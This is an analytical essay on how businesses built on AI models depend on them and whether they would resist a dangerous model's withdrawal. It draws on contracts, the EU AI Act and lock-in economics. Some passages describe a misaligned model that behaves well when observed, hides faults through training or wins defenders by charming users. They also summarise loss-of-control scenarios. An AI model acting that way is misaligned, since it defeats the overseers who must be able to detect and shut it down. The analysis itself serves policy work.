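# Businesses built on AI models and their resistance to a model's withdrawal

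## What downstream businesses depend on, and what withdrawal means

A small number of firms, called providers, train large general-purpose AI models and charge other companies to use them. These are called foundation models because many different products can run on them. The many companies whose products or operations rely on a provider's model are called downstream businesses. Withdrawing a model causes problems for the downstream businesses that rely on it, but if the model turns out to be dangerous and those businesses want to keep it running, everyone else has a problem too.

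A downstream firm usually uses a model through an API (application programming interface), which lets the firm's software send the model a request and get an answer. The model's files stay on computers that the provider or a cloud company controls. In *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*, Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026) describe the standard case, in which a startup making a coding assistant or a medical diagnostics tool buys this access because building its own model can cost hundreds of millions of dollars. They identify Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as the dominant providers.

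### From a lawyer's question to the model

Lexis+ with Protégé, a research and drafting assistant from LexisNexis, a publisher of case law and statutes, shows the layers. If a lawyer asks it to outline a strategy for a discrimination claim, the software first breaks the job into parts. Reihl, of LexisNexis, told VentureBeat that the company looks for the best model for each part, and that it used a model from the French firm Mistral to assess the query, alongside Anthropic's Claude models and OpenAI's GPT models. The software adds material from the LexisNexis library and sends the request on through a cloud company. LexisNexis' product page, *Lexis+ with Protégé*, names Microsoft Azure and Amazon's Bedrock, both of which resell access to models that other firms trained. The answer comes back the same way, and the lawyer can then edit the draft and send it to a client, who may never learn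 that an AI model was involved.

LexisNexis knows which models its product uses, but its customers know less. In December, LexisNexis (2025) announced a default setting that picks a model for each task, though lawyers can still choose one by name. The mode for strictly legal work blends models from several providers, and a law firm has no obvious way to tell which one wrote a given paragraph. More generally, *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026) notes that each party in such a supply chain can usually see and control only the components it manages. In *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues (2025) find that end users face the same limit, but that large enterprise customers can have notable influence over model suppliers.

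Even a software firm can lose track of which model its product runs on. Microsoft retired two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o on 31 March 2026 and automatically moved customers on its standard service to a different model, GPT-5.1. Customers can turn off this automatic upgrade, but then their products stop working on the retirement date. A firm that kept the default and missed the notices would have gone on serving its own customers with a model it had never tested.

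A law firm that does not know it relies on a particular model cannot resist that model's withdrawal. It will notice an outage and complain to LexisNexis. Organised resistance seems more likely to begin with the software firms and cloud companies, which know what they stand to lose and deal with the provider directly.

Some downstream businesses fine-tune a provider's model, which means they train it further on their own data. They have more to lose from a withdrawal than businesses that only name the model in their code. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) cites two firms that fine-tuned OpenAI models on proprietary legal data. The result is a complementary asset, which loses value if the model it was built for is withdrawn. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, a fine-tuned model runs only until OpenAI retires its base model.

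Thomson Reuters, the main rival of LexisNexis in legal research, has ended this dependence for part of its business. It started with an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without the developer's continuing consent, and trained it on its own legal content. The project cost about $40 million over two years, according to SiliconANGLE's *Thomson Reuters launches proprietary AI model for legal work* (2026). On its *Meet Thomson* page, Thomson Reuters promises customers that only the company can determine where the model runs and how it behaves. However, its legal assistant, CoCounsel, still uses outside providers' models for other tasks. Lawyers can also reach CoCounsel from inside Claude, so Anthropic is both a supplier and a sales channel for the company.

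### Why anyone would withdraw a model in use

Providers test models before release, but tests cover only a small fraction of what millions of users will try. Months later, someone may bypass a model's safeguards and use the model to plan cyberattacks. Researchers may discover that it has been giving deceptive answers, or that it has an ability nobody tested for. A model that was harmless as a chatbot may become exploitable once customers connect it to their email and payment systems.

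Suppliers' rules allow them to withdraw a model at short notice. OpenAI promises notice before it retires a model "unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster timeline", and Microsoft reserves the right to retire a model in an emergency if it proves to have compliance or security issues. Unscheduled interruptions do happen, such as the June 2026 suspension of two Anthropic models.

The most serious reason for withdrawal is misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its makers did not intend. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that whether people lose control of a model depends partly on its training and partly on "whether its developers are willing (or required) to hold it back". Customer resistance matters more here than with an ordinary defect. If a model misreads contracts, a month's delay in removing it means roughly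 another month of misread contracts. But a misaligned model may behave well whenever it is observed, so its makers cannot rely on its answers about itself, and further training may hide the fault without fixing it. Switching the model off is the remedy that depends least on its cooperation. If customers delay this by objecting, the model keeps its access to their files, code and accounts for longer. The evidence of misalignment will probably also be incomplete, which makes it easier for firms with money at stake to dispute.

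A model can gain defenders without scheming, just by being useful or charming. When OpenAI announced the end of API access to a version of GPT-4o, VentureBeat relayed one commentator's view that the users' campaign to save the model was evidence of a problem, because the model had become so good at pleasing people that it shaped their behaviour in ways that resisted its retirement. That argument is suggestive, but people also campaign to keep products that are merely good. The campaign also came from attached users, whose motives differ from those of a company protecting its revenue.

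### Three levels of withdrawal

Withdrawal means making a model already in use unavailable, whoever makes the decision. How much this harms downstream businesses depends on what else becomes unavailable at the same time.

In a model-level withdrawal, a provider withdraws one model and keeps its others available. Most of these withdrawals are routine. The LexisNexis announcement of December 2025 listed six models that lawyers could choose. Within a year, Anthropic had retired both Claude models on that list from the platforms it operates, Sonnet 4 in June and Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November 2026, according to its *Model deprecations* page. OpenAI set 11 December 2026 as the last day for two others on the list, GPT-5 and o3. The date a downstream business loses access to a model depends on where it buys that access. Microsoft retired the May 2024 version of GPT-4o almost seven months before the shutdown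 date OpenAI set for its own API. A provider can also retire a model without deleting it. Anthropic has committed to preserving the files of every model it has publicly released, so it could bring one back.

These retirements show that software firms can cope with losing a model when they know the date in advance and the same provider offers a newer one. They are weak evidence of how firms would cope in an emergency, when notice may be short and the recommended replacement may have the same fault.

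A provider-level withdrawal removes all of one provider's models but not its rivals'. Insolvency, a security breach or a government ban could cause one. It differs from a cut-off, in which a provider refuses to keep serving a particular customer or type of product while everyone else keeps access, though the effect on an affected customer may be the same.

Contracts give the customer little protection in either case. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* allow the company to end an agreement for convenience, or immediately if it reasonably believes that the law prohibits the service. The company may also suspend all or part of the service if it sees a risk to or attack on its systems, if supplying the customer would become materially more expensive, or if one of its own vendors stops supplying something it needs. It promises only reasonable efforts to give written notice of a suspension,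 and accepts no liability for the customer's losses. A downstream business that wanted to keep a dangerous model running would therefore need leverage from outside these standard terms, whether from the revenue it brings, a specially negotiated contract or politics.

A class-level withdrawal removes all models of a certain kind or capability, whoever makes them. Only a government or an agreement among providers can bring it about. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes Amodei's proposal for rules of roughly this reach, "blocking the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds" unless safety and security improve to match. LexisNexis uses several providers at once, a practice known as multi-homing. This protects it against the loss of any one model and largely against the loss of any one provider, but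 it would not help if the law removed every model good enough for the job. Thomson Reuters' own model would be harder for a regulator to withdraw, because the regulator could forbid its use but would have no provider to order to switch it off.

### The European Commission's power

Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission may, "where necessary and appropriate", request the provider of a general-purpose AI model (roughly, a foundation model) to restrict the model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission says this power has applied since 2 August 2026. Its *Article 93* page, consolidated to 27 July 2026, shows no amendment from that year's revision of the Act.

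The EU AI Act defines withdrawal and recall for AI systems, not for models. Withdrawing a system stops it from reaching more customers, while recalling it takes it out of service for customers who already have it. Shutting off a model that businesses already rely on is therefore closer to a recall.

The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) describes withdrawal as a measure for serious cases. That is a reasonable prediction of how it will be used, but Article 93 sets a looser condition. The article requires a "serious and substantiated concern" of systemic risk before the Commission can request mitigation measures, but the clause on withdrawal does not repeat that requirement. The AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for these models, may first open a structured dialogue with the provider. If the provider of a model with systemic risk then offers adequate commitments, the Commission can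 make them binding and close the matter. Article 93 gives the provider's customers no part in that dialogue. The Commission calls less formal "technical compliance dialogues" its first tool of choice. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. Because the article refers to "the model" in the singular, withdrawing a whole class of models would take a separate request to each provider. The article concerns the EU market, so customers elsewhere would be unaffected unless the providers chose to withdraw the models there too.

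| Level | Who can decide it | Notice | Substitute left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-level | The provider; a cloud reseller, on its own platform; the European Commission, by request to the provider | Anthropic: at least 60 days. OpenAI: at least six months for generally available models, less for safety reasons. Microsoft: at least 60 days, less in an emergency. Article 93: no fixed period | The provider's other models and all rival models |
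| Provider-level | The provider; a government that bars it from supplying | Anthropic: 30 days to end a contract for convenience, none if the law prohibits the service | Rival providers' models; open-weight models |
| Class-level | A government, or several together; providers by agreement | No general rule | Models outside the class, older software, human staff |

### Withholding a model

A provider can also withhold a model by declining to train or release it, which affects businesses differently from withdrawal. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The company had also delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data, by at least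 six weeks. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, adds that no security incident caused the delay. Anthropic kept selling its existing models throughout (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*).

No outside business had yet built on the models affected by the pause. Some customers had perhaps planned around a better model and had to wait, but nobody's product stopped working, and most of the immediate cost fell on the company that made the decision. In a withdrawal, much of the cost falls on customers who had no say in it, so the calm reception of the pause is poor evidence that a withdrawal would go as smoothly. Amodei had asked for both powers earlier in the year, when he wrote that the release of models that fail high safety standards should be "blocked or reversed" (quoted in Axios, *Anthropic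 CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). Reversing a release is harder than blocking one because other firms have by then built on the model.

Views differ on whether businesses that depend on a model would resist its withdrawal after the model proved dangerous, and whether they could prevent it. One view is that they would resist, and that their dependence would let them block the withdrawal. Another is that most would switch to a different model, and that governments or providers would overrule the rest. A third, from the customers' side, is that continued access deserves protection in its own right.

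## The view that dependent businesses will block the withdrawal of a harmful model

The prediction that businesses would keep a dangerous model in use depends on four steps, all of which must hold. First, firms spend money fitting their products to a model. Second, that spending loses its value if the model is withdrawn. Third, the firms that stand to lose it organise to keep the model. Fourth, the provider or government deciding on the withdrawal delays it or gives up. Economists have explained the first two steps in general terms, and scholars of technology and climate politics have explained the last two. Writers on AI risk have applied parts of the argument to AI.

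### What ties a firm to a model

A prompt is the written instruction that a firm's software sends to the model with each request. Developers adjust its wording until one model answers reliably, but another model may respond differently to the same words. Hopkins and colleagues note that an application built around one model's quirks may be costly to move, and that providers can increase this dependence by bundling developer tools with the model. Firms also have to repeat their tests. A legal software company might keep hundreds of questions with approved answers, and its staff would have to rerun them on a new model and investigate whatever changed. But good tests also shorten a move, because they quickly show whether the replacement is good enough.

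Fine-tuning makes a firm more dependent on a model, because the firm usually cannot take the tuned model elsewhere. It keeps the data and can use them to train another model, but it has to pay for training and checking again.

Agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks by operating other software, add further ties. A firm has to connect them to its databases, set their permissions and often store a memory of their earlier work. If the provider holds that memory in its own format, the customer may be unable to move it. In *When Digitalization Transforms Itself*, Schieferdecker (2026) describes a deeper form of this dependence, in which a company fits its agents' workflows, its tests and its store of technical knowledge to one model or platform. Schieferdecker calls this software production lock-in, because the company comes to rely on an outside supplier for its ability to make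 and change its own software. If the model were withdrawn, the company would have to rewrite its product for a new one without the tools it normally uses to write software. Schieferdecker explains how this can happen but does not measure how often it does.

Staff skills are probably a weaker tie to a particular model. Employees learn where a model tends to go wrong and how to phrase requests for it, but some of that knowledge carries over to other models.

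Security certification can keep a firm with its current model provider even when the engineering needed to switch is easy. Banks, hospitals and government agencies commonly review a supplier's security before they let it handle their data. A software firm that changes provider may have to repeat the review with each of these customers, at the customer's pace.

In a committed-spend contract, a customer promises to buy a minimum amount over a year or more in return for a discount. A firm that moves to a rival halfway through may pay twice, so the contract gives it a good reason to stay with its provider but little reason to fight a model's withdrawal. If the provider has other models, the firm can usually spend the money on those. If the provider stops supplying altogether, it will struggle to demand payment for a service it no longer offers.

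Finally, the firm is tied to the model by promises to its own customers. It may have guaranteed that its product will be available 99.9% of the time, or that it will process insurance claims within a day. If the model is withdrawn, the firm may owe refunds or lose the customers, and under standard terms like Anthropic's it cannot recover the loss from the provider. The firm also takes this loss within hours, while most of the others are rebuilding costs it can spread over weeks.

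How much each tie costs a firm depends on the level of the withdrawal. The comparison below is based on how the ties work, not on measurements.

| Tie | One model goes | One provider's models go | A whole class goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts and tests | Staff adjust the prompts and rerun the tests | The same, probably with more adjustment | Prompts lose most of their value |
| Fine-tuning | The firm loses the tuned model and keeps the data | The same | The firm keeps the data but has no comparable model to train |
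| Agent tools and memory | Mostly carry over | Staff rebuild the connections and may lose the memory | Mostly lose their value |
| Security certification | Usually still valid | The review starts again for the new provider | No comparable supplier to approve |
| Staff skills | Mostly carry over | Partly carry over | The firm needs people who can work without the model |
| Committed spending | Goes to the provider's other models | Probably lapses, or goes to rival models if a cloud company holds the contract | Probably lapses, or goes to weaker models |
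| Service promises | The firm can keep them if the new model is good enough | At risk during the move | The firm probably breaks some of them |

The first step of the argument therefore holds, since firms do build things to fit one model. The second step is much weaker for the loss of one model than for the loss of a whole class of models. How long a switch takes in practice has to be measured, and even firms closely tied to one model might be able to switch with little difficulty.

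### Whether dependence gives customers leverage

A firm can lose a great deal from a decision and still have no influence over it. A distinction drawn by the economist David Teece helps to separate loss from influence. In *Profiting from Technological Innovation* (1986), he observed that an invention makes money only in combination with what he called complementary assets, such as manufacturing and distribution. Generic assets need no tailoring to the invention. With specialised assets, either the asset needs the invention or the invention needs the asset, but not both. With cospecialised assets, each needs the other.

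Most of what a downstream business builds around a model makes the business dependent on the provider, but not the reverse. For example, the owner of a library of prompts written for Claude will lose money if Anthropic withdraws the model, and has nothing to withhold in return. A cloud company that has built data centres around one provider's models is closer to the cospecialised case, in which each side depends on the other. It could bargain because the provider also needs the data centres.

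LexisNexis' most valuable property is its collection of case law. Model providers cannot easily reproduce the collection, and it works with any capable model, so it would keep its value if one model were withdrawn. The size of a downstream business is therefore a poor guide to how hard it would fight a withdrawal.

The economics of switching costs supports the same conclusion. Farrell and Klemperer's *Coordination and Lock-In* (2007) argues that these costs bind customers to a vendor when rival products are incompatible, giving the vendor market power over them after the first sale. Vendors anticipate this, so they compete for new customers with introductory offers and price wars and recover the money later. Farrell and Klemperer distinguish switching costs from network effects, where a product becomes more useful as more people use it and the vendor gains power over other buyers as well.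 They conclude that firms probably make their products incompatible too often, and favour policies that promote compatibility.

In this theory the locked-in customer is the weak party. The customers who most need a model have the least credible threat to leave, so the theory gives little reason to expect them to stop a provider from withdrawing its own model. It gives more reason to expect resistance when a government orders the withdrawal and the provider objects. The provider and its customers then both want to keep the model available, and the provider can cite its customers' dependence as a reason to leave it in place.

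Dependence may also protect a harmful model before anyone has proposed withdrawing it. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, built a mathematical model of a vendor that sells an AI system and a customer that deploys it. The vendor first chooses how easy its system is to audit and how much to spend on reducing harm. The customer then decides whether to buy and how closely to monitor the system. Monitoring costs money, and it pays only if evidence of harm lets the customer recover some of its losses, through compensation or a believable threat to leave. The central relation is:

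effective recourse = δ / (1 + s)

Here s is the switching cost, and δ is the share of its exposure to harm that a customer with evidence could recover if switching were free. When s is 1, the customer has half of that recourse, and when s is 9, it has a tenth. A customer with little recourse has little reason to look for problems, so it produces less evidence. A regulator that needs evidence then imposes fewer penalties, and the vendor spends less on safety. The vendor still meets the documentation standard, because no one would buy from it otherwise, but it has no reason to go further. Burnat and Davidson call the result proxy compliance.

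In the worked example, the probability of harm is 0.60 if the vendor does nothing. It falls to 0.37 when the switching cost, s, is 9 and to 0.27 when s is 1. Solving the same equations with s at zero gives about 0.21, so removing the switching cost would still leave about a third of the original risk. Sufficiently strong independent audits bring the risk to zero however high the switching cost is. Lock-in makes the problem worse in this model, but poor access to evidence can cause it without much lock-in.

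The numbers illustrate the mechanism and are not estimates for real firms. The model assumes one vendor, one round of decisions, a switching cost set outside the model, and a level of risk that both sides know. It does not include a withdrawal or lobbying. It is relevant to withdrawal because locked-in customers may stop checking. A government that depends on their reports would then learn late that an AI model is dangerous, and would have less evidence when it tried to act.

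### From threatened assets to politics

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British historian of science David Collingridge gave the classic account of why societies control technologies too late. "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen", he wrote (quoted in Technology Liberation Front's *The pacing problem, the Collingridge dilemma, technological determinism*, 2018). By the time the need is plain, he continued, change has become expensive, difficult and slow, because so much of the economy has grown up around the technology. One of his examples was the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people built and used cars, but nobody could predict the air pollution they would cause.

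The comparison between cars and AI models holds only in part. By the time the harm from cars was clear, millions of people owned one and had arranged their lives around driving. A model behind an API remains technically easy to switch off however many firms rely on it, although the consequences for those firms grow with their dependence. The comparison is much closer for an open-weight model, which anyone can copy.

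Collingridge explained why late control is costly. In *Asset Revaluation and the Existential Politics of Climate Change*, Colgan, Green and Hale (2021) offer a theory of who resists it and how hard. They distinguish owners of assets that cause climate change, such as oil fields, from owners of assets that climate change threatens, such as coastal property. Each group tries to protect the value of what it owns. Politics becomes "existential", in their sense, when an owner could completely lose something of central importance. They exclude cases where people can switch to a substitute, as when tariffs make avocados too expensive and shoppers complain but buy another fruit.

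These conditions apply to some downstream businesses more than others. A startup whose only product is a thin layer of software over one provider's models could go out of business if that provider disappeared and no rival's models would do. Withdrawing a whole class of models could put many firms in that position at once. But when a provider withdraws one model and offers a similar one, its customers are in the same position as the avocado buyers. They have a grievance, but the theory gives little reason to expect a fight for survival.

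Colgan and colleagues also describe two ways assets give their owners power. Owners can spend money on lobbying, as the five largest private oil companies did when they spent more than $200 million a year to influence climate policy. They also benefit when policymakers, without being asked, avoid harming an important part of the economy. In the early years of climate politics, fossil fuel companies relied largely on this second kind of power and put little effort into fighting environmentalists. If the same happened with AI, a government might leave a dangerous model in service because hospitals and banks used it, and observers would see no lobbying campaign.

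The theory also gives a reason for optimism. Asset owners' power depends on what their assets are worth, so a policy that lowers the assets' value also weakens the people defending them. According to the University of Toronto's page on *Existential Politics*, a later book by Green, she wants governments to create new owners of green assets who will fight those defenders. With AI models, some of these opponents already exist. When one provider's models are withdrawn, its rivals gain customers, and so do the software firms that built on the rivals' models. These companies have good reason to support the withdrawal, or at least to keep quiet. A class-level withdrawal would remove this division, since almost everyone in the industry would lose.

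### How far writers on AI make this argument

Christiano (2019), in *What failure looks like*, describes a future in which AI systems get better at pursuing goals that are easy to measure, such as profit or a low number of complaints, while people gradually lose the ability to steer. In the passage most relevant here, he writes that large attempts to fix the problem will eventually face opposition from "the collective optimization of millions of optimizers pursuing simple goals". He later says that people could hardly withstand a chain of failures among automated systems without a large effort to reduce their dependence on fragile machines, "which might itself be very expensive". He also thinks people may be unable to organise a response until a smaller disaster has served as a clear warning.

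Both passages concern dependence that makes correction difficult, but neither is about software companies defending a supplier. The optimizers are mainly AI systems and the institutions that use them, at a time when human reasoning has already lost much of its influence. Christiano mentions corporate lobbying only as a comparison, remarking that the early stages would look much like companies lobbying against the public interest. He explains how a whole society could become unable to turn back, but gives no reason to think that today's customers of one provider could prevent a model's withdrawal.

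*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of the economy, culture and the state through many small steps, each of which replaces some human work with AI. Companies that gain from the replacement would promote it, "using their growing economic power to shape both policy and public opinion", and would become richer and more influential as a result. The paper gives the tobacco industry as an example of companies that influenced both policy and culture for decades. It adds that companies building AI systems already have an incentive to oppose some regulation to protect future profits.

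That last remark is about providers. The wider argument also covers downstream businesses, including any firm that replaces staff with AI, but it concerns their interest in using AI at all, not their loyalty to a particular model. A company could lobby for the freedom to automate and still replace one provider's model with another's in an afternoon. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. A withdrawal would be an interruption, so the scenarios mostly assume that models won't be withdrawn, which a test of this view would have to examine.

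A mechanism described in *Gradual Disempowerment* is perhaps the best reason to expect resistance to a class-level withdrawal to increase over time. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms and workers to stop investing in human skills once they believe that AI will soon do the work. Suppose an insurer automates its claims department and trains no new claims handlers for five years. If the law then removes every model good enough to process claims, the insurer cannot go back to handling them manually, because the people who knew how have left. Each year without training would increase its loss from a withdrawal, even if it wrote no new prompts.

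### Whether the losers would organise

The weakest step in the argument is the assumption that businesses facing losses will have influence. Colgan and colleagues draw on two American social scientists, Mancur Olson and James Q. Wilson, who argued that people with small, scattered interests struggle to organise and so have limited influence on regulation. Suppose that a withdrawal would cost 10,000 small firms $50,000 each, or $500 million in total, and that a $5 million campaign would have an even chance of preventing it. If the firms split the bill, each would pay $500, which is clearly worthwhile. But every firm benefits whether or not it contributes, so each is better off letting the others pay. Moving its own product to another model is also a more dependable use of each firm's time and money.

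Many of these firms do not know each other, some compete, and a few may not know which model they rely on. An emergency withdrawal can take effect within hours, long before the firms could agree on a joint response. They would often be left trying to get the model restored, which is harder than keeping a working model available.

Supporters of the view can reasonably reply that the provider can do the organising. It has every customer's contact details and usage records, it already employs account managers and lobbyists, and with billions of dollars of revenue at stake it can pay for a campaign alone. It could send each customer an estimate of the disruption and a draft letter to a legislator in one afternoon. Colgan and colleagues find that mobilisation is easiest for people who already belong to a shared institution for other reasons, and a provider's customer base is a partial substitute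 for one. A large cloud company or the lobbying groups that represent startups could also do the organising.

The reply works only if the provider wants to keep the model. A provider that chose the withdrawal will use the same contact list to tell customers how to switch to another model. Even a provider that disagrees with a government order may prefer to sell its customers a replacement, especially if a public campaign would associate it with a product that later hurts someone. The reply is therefore most persuasive when a government acts against a provider that has no substitute, which is most likely in a class-level withdrawal. Several providers would then have the same motive and could share the cost of a campaign.

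The people the withdrawal would protect are even more scattered than the firms, and most will not know they are at risk. If nobody organises these people, downstream businesses might win even with a poor campaign.

### Whether the decision-maker would give way

Resistance can do damage just by delaying a withdrawal, and uncertainty about the danger makes delay easier. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, describes research by Ludwig, Hilborn and Walters on fisheries and other natural resources. They argued that when nobody knows how much fishing a stock can bear, political pressure favours the more optimistic estimates, and people overfish. The article also finds that environmental disputes have been slowest and most bitter where scientists had just discovered how the harm occurs, because honest scientific doubt then mixes with arguments from people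 who have money at stake. Both problems would arise if someone claimed that a model was secretly misaligned.

A government could try to buy off the resistance. Colgan and colleagues recall that Britain's Parliament compensated slave owners when it abolished slavery, while in the United States bargaining failed and a civil war followed. They add that owners who expect a better offer later have a reason to refuse the first one. Compensating downstream businesses would be a far smaller matter, and many might accept a payment that covers the cost of moving to another model.

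History does not support the strongest form of the view, in which control fails once enough people depend on a technology. The UCLA article reports that interests build up around technologies and obstruct control, but that the United States and other industrial democracies have still brought many technological risks under control. Supporters of regulation often failed once or twice before succeeding, as the harm grew and became harder to deny. Cars, for example, polluted heavily at first and became cleaner over the following decades. The article also finds that control is easier where a technology runs in a small number of facilities with competent operators, as nuclear power does. Models served through an API have the same advantage.

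But the article counts late control as a success only if the damage builds up slowly and people can reverse it. A delay of several years in cleaning up exhaust fumes harmed many people but still left time to act. If a model could help someone release a pathogen, or could copy itself to computers outside its maker's control, and businesses delayed its withdrawal by a few weeks, the harm that the withdrawal was meant to prevent might happen in that time.

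## The view that customers would switch or be overruled

There are two reasons to expect little effective resistance to a withdrawal. Most downstream businesses may be able to switch to another model so cheaply that resisting is not worth the trouble. Those that cannot switch may depend so heavily on their provider that they would fail if they resisted.

### Leaving instead of protesting

The economist Albert Hirschman's 1970 book, *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, describes two options for customers who are unhappy with a product. They can stop buying it, which he called exit, or complain and press for changes, which he called voice. Leaving is usually easy for a shopper, while complaining takes time, effort and sometimes money. The easier it is to leave, the less likely people are to complain.

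Hirschman wrote about customers whose supplier has got worse. In a withdrawal, the provider or a government takes away a model that customers may be happy with. Exit then means moving to a substitute, and voice means campaigning to keep the old model. The comparison of costs still applies: if a firm can move its customer-service software to another model for $20,000 of staff time, it has little reason to spend $50,000 on a campaign that might fail.

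Exit also weakens the protest of those who stay. In Hirschman's example, the parents who care most about quality are the first to move their children from a declining state school to private schools, so the state school loses the people who would have pressed it hardest to improve. Among firms that use AI models, those with large engineering teams can probably switch fastest, and they could also run the best campaigns.

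Hirschman (1980), in an article also called *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, admitted that he had too readily assumed exit was easy. A manufacturer that buys a specialised part from one of a few suppliers often spends time and money teaching the supplier what it needs. It would have to do so again with a new supplier, so voice becomes more attractive. A firm that has fine-tuned a model is in much the same position.

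He also thought that car buyers who dislike a design buy a different car, but that a safety problem makes some of them protest, because they find it rewarding to take part in a public cause. With a dangerous model, this effect would mostly favour withdrawal, since the people who protest would be those who want the model gone.

### Several models behind one interface

Software can make it easy to switch providers. A firm can send its requests through a gateway, a program that translates each request into the format a given provider expects. The firm can then change provider by changing a setting, although staff still have to check that the new provider's answers are good enough.

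Microsoft is building a system that keeps the harness (the software around a model that gives it instructions and tools), context and memory separate from any one family of models, according to the transcript of its July earnings call (Microsoft, 2026). Satya Nadella, its chief executive, told investors that this helps with business continuity "because every model is substitutable". He gave the clothing company Levi Strauss as an example of a customer that uses both OpenAI and Anthropic models, on a platform that will hold more than 1,000 specialised agents.

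A firm that keeps its agents' memory outside the model still has that memory if the model is withdrawn, which removes one of the stronger ties between the firm and its provider. But Nadella was describing a system that Microsoft sells, and firms that adopt it may come to depend on Microsoft instead. He also promoted the efficiency of Microsoft's own models, according to CRN's *Microsoft CEO Nadella Touts AI Model Choice, Resilience*. A day before the call, Sunil (2026) reported in *Nadella warns companies relying on one AI model may not survive* that he had warned firms that had not spread their risk. He would not have needed to warn them if they could all switch already.

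Others base the claim on the market. Messer (2026), who built the marketing network LinkShare, argues in *Rent the model. Own the harness. Own the network* that models are becoming a commodity because the best open-weight models have nearly caught up with the best closed ones and are still far cheaper. He expects providers to respond by tying customers to the layer around the model. He cites Oracle as a precedent. Its databases supported the standard language SQL, but also an extended version that no other database could run. Companies wrote decades of business logic in that version, so leaving Oracle meant rewriting all that code.

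The venture capitalist Tomasz Tunguz reports in *A Change in AI Strategy* (2026) that OpenAI cut the price of its Luna model by more than 80% to win customers, and that the most advanced models were losing share to others. Sellers of interchangeable goods behave this way, but Farrell and Klemperer's theory predicts that sellers also fight price wars over customers they expect to lock in. Low prices therefore show that providers are competing for business, but not that a firm that has already built on one model can easily leave.

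### Software written by a model and software that runs on one

Klotz (2026) compares two kinds of dependence in *The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited*. A company that buys business software from a vendor such as SAP or Oracle stores its data in the vendor's formats and arranges its work around the vendor's product, and it has to redo both if it leaves. A company that uses AI agents to write its own software depends on an AI provider instead, but it owns the code. Klotz calls this dependence "generally less binding" because several providers offer comparable models and the company can take its code, including the business logic written into it, when it moves.

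The argument is sound for software that a model has written. If Claude wrote a company's payroll program and Anthropic then withdrew Claude, the company could still pay its staff. But a legal assistant app that sends every question to Claude would stop working. Klotz's comparison therefore applies to many ordinary companies but leaves out many of the businesses that a withdrawal would hurt most.

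Schieferdecker worries about software production lock-in under the same arrangement. The payroll program would keep running, but the company might struggle to change it when tax rules changed. How serious this is depends on whether another provider's agent could take over the code. Klotz expects it usually could, though he notes firms need their own checks because the same request can produce different results. He presents his framework as conceptual and has not tested it on real companies. He also disagrees with Messer about open models as a fallback, because he finds they still lag behind the best commercial ones.

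### How a provider can squeeze its customers

Some businesses cannot switch model providers cheaply, and their provider may also be their competitor. *The Inference Bottleneck* (Besanson, 2026) analyses this situation mathematically. Inference means running a trained model to get answers, and the bottleneck is the provider's control over inference.

The analysis has one provider, several independent developers and a population of consumers. The provider sells access to its model and also runs its own application. The developers build competing applications on the same model, and each consumer chooses one application. Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code is in roughly the position of the provider's application, because it competes with tools such as GitHub Copilot and Replit that can use Anthropic's models through the API. Besanson found no public evidence, as of April 2026, that Anthropic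 favored its own tool.

The provider moves first. It sets a price for access and decides how good a service to give itself and its rivals. Service here includes the speed of answers, the number of requests a customer may send, the amount of text the model can read at once, and access to new features. The developers see the terms and decide whether to build on the model. Those that do then choose how much to invest in their own applications. The quality that consumers experience is:

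Q = αq + (1 − α)e

Here q is the quality of the provider's service, e is the developer's own effort, and α is the share of overall quality that comes from the service. Besanson puts α at 0.7 to 0.8 for coding tools, which is a judgement, not a measurement. If α is 0.75 and the provider lowers q by 0.2, the quality of the rival developer's product falls by 0.15. To make up for that, the developer would have to raise e by 0.6, three times the cut in q.

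All this can happen without a price rise. A coding assistant that takes nine seconds to answer instead of three will lose users, even though its developer pays the same for each request. Losing users makes investing in the product less worthwhile, so it falls further behind.

It is hard to prove that a company deliberately made a model worse. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, developers complained that the previous version had deteriorated, and some suspected that the company had moved computing power to other projects. Anthropic denied doing so deliberately. Besanson treats the suspicion as a hypothesis to test, because ordinary capacity shortages could look the same from outside.

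Giving rivals worse service pays when this condition holds:

αm s₀[(1 − s₀) + s₁] > pρη / q

The left side is what the provider's own application gains from a wider quality gap. It depends on the application's profit margin m, its market share s₀ and the share s₁ of each rival. The right side is the API revenue that the provider gives up. Here p is the price of API access, ρ is the probability that a rival uses the model, and η measures how readily rivals leave or stay away when the service gets worse.

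As a simpler example, suppose a provider earns $9 million a year from a rival developer. If the provider worsens the service and the developer stays, the provider gains $3 million from users who move to its own application. If the developer leaves, the provider loses the $9 million. Worsening the service pays only if the chance of the developer leaving is below one in four.

That chance falls as the developer builds more around the model. Besanson calls the provider's resulting strategy "open early, closed late". The provider treats everyone equally at first so that developers come and invest. It then lowers the quality of service until a developer is only just better off staying. At that point the developer earns less than it could elsewhere, and the difference is exactly the cost of switching.

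The provider can also reserve a better model for chosen customers. In April 2026 Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to about a dozen partners, citing safety. Besanson accepts that such limits can benefit society when a model is risky, and proposes rules for distinguishing safety limits from attempts to exclude rivals.

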